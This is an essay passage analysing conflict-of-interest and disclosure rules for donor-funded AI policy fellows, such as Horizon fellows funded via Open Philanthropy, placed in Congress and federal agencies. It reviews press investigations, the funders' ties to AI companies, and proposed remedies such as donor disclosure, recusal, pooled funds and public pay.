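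Funders could easily test how much the label matters by removing the passages about future systems from some past applications and seeing whether reviewers still want to fund the same ones.

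## Conflicts of interest and the rules that apply

A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could improperly sway their official or professional judgement, even if they behave perfectly. Suppose Hannah is helping a federal agency write a rule for AI companies. If she owns shares in one of them, she has an actual conflict. If she worked on rural broadband instead, the conflict would only be potential, and would become actual when her boss moved her to AI. If she owns no shares but her salary comes from a donor who does, she has at least an apparent conflict, because a sensible outsider might wonder whose interests she is serving.

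An employer can decide to cover all of these. Brookings, a Washington think tank that has hosted Horizon fellows, does so in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025), which also covers outside interests that might compromise the think tank's "commitment to objective and nonpartisan scholarship".

Federal conflict law is narrower and mostly concerns money. Hannah's fear that AI could kill everyone isn't a financial interest, so an agency can hire her, just as it can hire a committed environmentalist to work on clean air. Critics may still object to the influence of a donor who shares her fear and pays for her to be there, and making everyone sell their shares wouldn't address that objection.

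### Fellows in Congress

Both chambers of Congress bar private donors from subsidising official work, except through fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. Horizon's fellows on Capitol Hill depend on this exception. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, attributed their position to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act instead, which seems to be a mistake. The Act's regulations, in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), list the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office among the bodies that can borrow staff, but not the offices of members or committees.

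The Senate's written rule is strict. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars a fellow whose money comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" from working on issues related to that funder's interests. Another passage omits "primarily" and applies the ban to any outside funder. Fellows must also avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest involving their sponsor.

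The guidance doesn't define "interest". If the word means a financial stake, the ban covers a fellow only when her funder has money in the industry. If it includes policy aims, a fellow whose salary came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna could hardly have worked on AI. The supervising senator must check that the fellowship is mainly educational, but has a reason to be lenient because the office gets an expert for free.

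Fellows must also follow rules on their own finances. Anyone who works full-time for the Senate for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to its code of conduct. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest* explains that staff may not use their positions to advance legislation whose main purpose is to benefit themselves or their immediate families financially. Most committee staff must also sell substantial holdings that their committee's actions could directly affect, unless the Ethics Committee lets them keep the holdings.

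According to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a fellow in the House shouldn't have duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to her sponsor or anyone else she is affiliated with, apart from broadening her own knowledge. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company may pay a scientist while she works for the Science Committee, as long as she avoids legislation that would directly benefit the company. The rule is harder to apply to a Horizon fellow, because an AI bill doesn't obviously benefit Horizon, even if it benefits Horizon's donors.

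According to the manual, the House technically can't enforce its rules against people who aren't its employees. It can still discipline the member who hosts them. In the 1990s, for instance, the ethics committee found that Newt Gingrich had used a volunteer's services inappropriately.

### Fellows in federal agencies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers fellows in the executive branch. A nonprofit qualifies to lend staff if one of its main functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities concerned with public management. The borrowed worker must have held a career position at the nonprofit for at least 90 days, and everyone involved must sign a written agreement. The agency that wants the worker decides whether the nonprofit qualifies. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, doesn't have to approve the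 assignment.

Once Hannah starts work, Title 5 of the U.S. Code makes her subject to the same main criminal laws on conflicts of interest as other federal employees. Section 208 of the criminal code forbids an official to take a substantial part in a "particular matter" in which she, her spouse or her outside employer has a financial interest. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic legal study of the IPA, explains that broad policy for a large and varied group doesn't count as a particular matter, but a measure aimed at a "discrete and identifiable class" does. Hannah could therefore probably work safely on a national plan for AI education. A rule for the few companies that train the most advanced models would probably be a particular matter, so she would have to ask whether she or Horizon could gain or lose money from it.

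Section 208 doesn't treat a donor's investments as a conflict of interest for a fellow merely because the donor funds her employer. A Horizon fellow could therefore legally help write a rule for a company partly owned by Horizon's biggest donor, if neither she nor Horizon had a stake in it. Most of the critics' complaints about AI fellows concern this gap.

Inspectors general have objected when an employer's interest is direct. Cui and colleagues describe a woman on loan to the housing department from 2011 to 2014 who ran the office that developed regulations for public housing bodies. She was also deputy director of a nonprofit that represented those bodies. The department's inspector general called this an "inherent conflict of interest". At the Pentagon, a manager on loan from a government laboratory directed $40.8 million of contracts, including about $11 million to that laboratory.

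Academics have more freedom because regulations let someone on leave from a university work on generally applicable measures that affect the university's finances. A CSET researcher on leave from Georgetown could therefore take on work that might be off limits to a Horizon fellow, even though Open Philanthropy was the main funder of both CSET and Horizon.

Section 209 bans anyone outside government from supplementing an official's pay for government work. The IPA applies this ban to borrowed staff but lets their usual employer keep paying them, whether or not the agency reimburses the employer. Horizon can therefore pay Hannah her agreed salary, but a donor couldn't legally send her a bonus for her work at the agency.

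The executive branch's impartiality rules also apply to Hannah's previous job. According to the Office of Government Ethics, an official has a "covered relationship" with a former employer for one year. If Hannah had just left OpenAI, she would normally have to stay out of matters, such as a contract with OpenAI, where a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality.

### What the public can find out

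The Senate has the better disclosure rule. Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires the supervisor of an outside-paid fellow to report who pays her and how much. The supervisor must file these reports when the fellow starts, every quarter, and when she leaves. But the supervisor only has to name the source of the pay, which for Hannah is Horizon. The reports don't have to include Open Philanthropy or anyone else who gave Horizon the money. Horizon's tax filings don't always identify the original donors either, because some of its largest gifts came through donor-advised funds.

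Senate offices have often ignored even this limited rule. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, reviewed all 2,014 forms on file in April 2016. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* reports that about 27% of the forms didn't identify who was paying and 24% left out the amount. Some offices had hosted fellows without filing anything. The House didn't require any forms.

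Horizon's arrangement has precedents, though they don't justify it. POGO also found fellows whose work was close to their sponsors' interests, years before Horizon existed. An engineers' association paid one man $120,000 a year to work on energy policy for Senator Harry Reid, and he stayed for almost four years. The contractor that ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory paid for a fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office while Alexander was winning the national laboratories an exemption from a law on technology spending.

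A fellow's own finances often stay private as well. Senate fellows must file a financial disclosure report if they work more than 60 days and earn more than a threshold ($150,160 in 2025). Horizon's standard salary is below that, so most of its Senate fellows probably won't have to file, though its senior fellows earn enough that they will.

Whether a worker on loan to an agency has to disclose her finances depends on the post. There is no public list of people on IPA assignments, although they filled nearly one in eight positions at the National Science Foundation in 2022. Agencies stopped having to send OPM copies of their agreements in 1996. When Congress's auditors recommended in 2022 that OPM collect better data, OPM objected that this would be a burden and would discourage agencies from using the programme. Outsiders usually have to file a freedom of information request to see an agreement.

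### Politico's investigation

Politico published its investigation on 13 October 2023, while the Senate was holding closed meetings with AI executives and researchers. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Photographs showed at least two of them at a September meeting closed to the press. Open Philanthropy also stated on a web page that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation".

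Tim Stretton, who worked on congressional oversight at POGO, said fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He also said they shouldn't draft laws or brief legislators on subjects where their backers could profit, which he called "a conflict of interest." This second objection was about Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned with openness. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the source of the money, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby using a supposedly independent foundation to place foreign policy experts in congressional offices. "Mask" seems too strong, since Open Philanthropy had published the grant and the first fellows' names on its website. But Skaggs was right that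 a legislator who met a Horizon fellow might not know who funded the fellowship.

Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and didn't send fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, called the suggestion of financial motives "misguided" and argued that rules for the most advanced models would cost the big companies most. Several host offices said their fellows worked under supervision. One Senate committee said its fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act.

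Levine may well be right about motives. Moskovitz and Tuna are giving away a fortune, so profit is an unlikely motive. But conflict rules exist because outsiders can't see motives. Under the federal regulations, a financial interest includes the potential for loss as well as gain, so a rule that cost Anthropic money would still affect anyone who owned part of it.

Politico established the donors' ties to the companies and showed that fellows were working on AI policy, but it didn't show that any fellow had changed a bill to help Anthropic or OpenAI. Stretton's complaint that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" also goes further than the evidence, since a philanthropist with shares in an AI company, rather than the companies themselves, was paying for most of these fellows.

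### Cruz's letters

On 1 July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Commerce and Transportation Departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation. His letter to the Transportation Secretary, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites Politico's investigation. The White House had said that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days of Biden's AI order but had hired only 150 people into AI roles. Cruz asked who had done the work and suspected that outside organisations had lent the staff. He set a deadline of 15 July for a list of everyone on loan, their duties and copies of their agreements. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported the letters on 9 July.

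The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, presents this as a story about technology companies. The letter's evidence is mostly about two rich men, Moskovitz and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who no longer ran the companies where they made their fortunes. Cruz still concluded that "large AI technology companies" were steering policy from the inside. He didn't identify any decision that a borrowed official had made to help one of these companies.

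Cruz's complaint about records was much stronger, because the public couldn't easily find out who was on loan or who paid them. No reply from the four agencies seems to have become public, and Cruz couldn't compel one as a minority member. That September he also wrote to Jason Matheny about RAND's part in the AI order. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), he asked Matheny to identify every RAND employee, fellow and consultant who had worked with or for the federal government.

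### The ties to Anthropic

Some of the connections that worried critics in 2023 have ended.

| Person | Role in October 2023 | Tie to Anthropic then | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Open Philanthropy's main donor | Investor since 2021 | Moved his stake to his charity in 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants | One of four board members | Left the board in 2024 |
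| Holden Karnofsky | Directed Open Philanthropy's AI strategy | Married to its president, Daniela Amodei | Left to work at Anthropic |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND | Trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Left the trust in December 2023 |

Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment round in Anthropic. He told Politico that any returns would go back into philanthropy, but at that point the public had only his word for it. The Washington Examiner reports that he later transferred the stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer get richer from it, but grantees who depend on the charity still have a reason to want Anthropic to do well. If the stake doubled in value, the charity would have another $500 million to give away. Selling the shares and investing the money elsewhere would remove this conflict too.

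In 2023, a Horizon fellow drafting an AI law had an apparent conflict because of her funder's stake. She had an actual financial conflict only if she owned shares herself or stood to gain in some other way. The financial conflict is weaker today, and Horizon has more donors. But the Senate's ban on working on a funder's interests could still apply if those interests include policy aims. The former OpenAI employee in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would have had an actual conflict if they had kept a stake in the company and helped with the senator's licensing plan. Politico didn't report whether they had done either.

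Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, but as a member of its board, Muehlhauser still owed the company loyalty. If a group had applied to Open Philanthropy for money to campaign for strict rules on Anthropic, he would have had conflicting duties to Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. That conflict ended when he left the board.

Matheny was in a similar position after he joined Anthropic's trust, which helps choose the company's directors, in September 2023. The next month the White House issued the AI order that RAND had contributed to, which included reporting duties that could apply to Anthropic. RAND told Politico that it had reviewed the trust role and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". Still, the head of an institution that advises on AI rules shouldn't also help oversee an AI company, and Matheny was right to leave the trust.

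If Karnofsky had been a federal official, his wife's stake in Anthropic would have counted as his own. He worked for a private grantmaker, so the federal criminal conflict-of-interest law didn't apply, and it was up to Open Philanthropy whether he stepped aside from decisions affecting Anthropic. His move has ended that conflict, but the marriage continues, and it is still fair to ask about it if his former colleagues fund work that affects Anthropic.

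Sam Altman and Moskovitz also had a business relationship when Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, the year before. The grant gave Open Philanthropy no shares.

The conflict-of-interest case against Ben Buchanan is weaker than his critics suggest. Georgetown kept paying him while he worked in the White House, but documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers paid his salary, not Open Philanthropy. He could appear to have a conflict because he came from CSET, which relied on Open Philanthropy, and worked on chip controls that Anthropic later supported. But Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic gave Buchanan no stake in the company, and as an academic on leave he was covered by the university exemption. He told the Examiner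 that he "scrupulously complied" with the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. His White House service ended with Biden's term.

### Schmidt, Sacks and the reporters

Schmidt used the same route before Horizon existed. Politico reported in 2022 that he was helping to pay for officials in the White House science office and for dozens of jobs across the administration. In response, Senator Chuck Grassley began a review of the IPA in January 2023. Suresh Venkatasubramanian later called Open Philanthropy's network "the same playbook". Schmidt also had investments in AI, so the appearance of a conflict was at least as strong. But Cruz complained that the science office was working on algorithmic discrimination, a subject that effective altruism's critics want government to take more seriously. A donor can use this route to support almost any view of AI. The placements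 under Biden have ended, but the law that allowed them hasn't changed.

David Sacks had a more direct conflict than any of the fellows are known to have had. He helped set AI policy in the White House while he was still a partner in a venture firm that invested in AI. The government can waive Section 208's ban if it decides that an official's holdings are unlikely to affect the work, and the White House gave Sacks written waivers in 2025. In November of that year, The New York Times counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among his investments. Sacks denied that he was profiting from the job. The waivers made his position legal but did not remove the conflict, and he had far more power than a fellow who drafts memos. He left the post in March 2026. His conflict does not make Horizon's funding any better, but it does make him a less credible critic of it.

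Reporters have no equivalent of Section 208. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* covers the donor-funded Tarbell fellowship for journalists, which had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The Examiner found that the fellows often wrote about AI safety and regulation. They also wrote about deepfakes, bias and data centres' energy use, which one wouldn't expect if the donors wanted only stories about extinction.

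Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it doesn't select fellows for their opinions. There is still an apparent conflict of interest when a fellow covers a Tarbell donor. Any newsroom could handle this well at no cost by disclosing the funding, as NBC News did when its Tarbell fellow reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC told readers that the institute helped fund Tarbell, which was paying the reporter.

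### What the organisations promise

Most organisations in the network promise that donors won't control their work. Horizon told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that its fundraising policy requires it to work independently of donors. RAND told Politico that it has strict guidelines against funders influencing its analysis. CSET said it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research, and the Center for a New American Security said it takes no institutional positions.

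These policies would help if a donor asked for a different conclusion, but they do little about a donor who funds people who already agree with him. Readers also can't learn from them whether the donor owns shares in a company that the research discusses. Brookings' policy is better on individual staff because it covers the appearance of a conflict, but a staff policy can't address a funder's own investments.

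Grantmakers need rules of their own, because their staff decide who gets the money. Open Philanthropy sometimes disclosed personal ties. When it announced the OpenAI grant in 2017, it disclosed Karnofsky's ties to Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and to Amodei's sister. That was commendably frank, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, and Karnofsky also joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. A stronger rule would keep anyone with such a tie out of the decision and require the grantmaker to publish the recusal. Astralis avoids part of the problem by refusing AI companies' money.

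### Which remedies would work

**Full donor disclosure** is the easiest of these changes to make. The Senate could add a line to its form for anyone who provides, say, more than a tenth of the sponsor's budget, and the House could adopt the same form. Sponsors would have to find out who made large gifts through donor-advised funds or turn the gifts down. For the agencies, Cui and colleagues suggest that OPM publish yearly figures on borrowed staff and list the senior ones by name, with their home institutions and pay arrangements. Some donors have good reasons to want privacy, but those reasons are weaker when their money pays for someone to work in government. Enforcement is the bigger difficulty, because a new line on the form will achieve little if offices leave it blank, as so many did before 2016.

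**Recusal by topic** means keeping fellows away from subjects that interest their funders. Stretton's version would be very restrictive. It would stop a Horizon fellow with a doctorate in machine learning from working on AI, even though her host wanted her for that work. The more causes a donor supported, the less that donor's fellows could do. A narrower rule would work better. It would let fellows advise on AI in general but keep them out of contracts, investigations and exemptions involving a company in which they or a major funder had a stake. Bills aimed at a handful of AI companies would still be difficult, and the office should at least put a permanent member of staff in charge of drafting them.

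**Pooled funds** combine gifts from many donors, so that no single donor can threaten a fellow's salary. They would also make it easier to comply with the Senate's rule about a single company or individual, but they might not satisfy the part about a single industry. If fifty Anthropic employees paid for a fellowship, or if Microsoft, OpenAI and Google did, the money would still come mainly from the AI industry. Pooling also makes it harder to see who gave what, so it needs to be accompanied by disclosure.

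**Public pay** would remove the donor from the relationship. TechCongress's Travis Moore told Roll Call that Congress's expertise "needs to live in-house", as Zwetsloot has also argued. The government wouldn't need a new agency to do this. It could reimburse the nonprofits that lend it staff, as it did with Georgetown for Buchanan. At Horizon's 2027 rate for a standard fellow, including the allowance for benefits, 25 government posts would cost less than $4 million a year. Congress would need to set up a similar arrangement for its own fellows.

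Under public pay, Horizon would still choose the candidates and donors would still pay for their training, so the change wouldn't resolve objections to the network's views. It also wouldn't have prevented Sacks's conflict, which came from his investments and not from who paid him.
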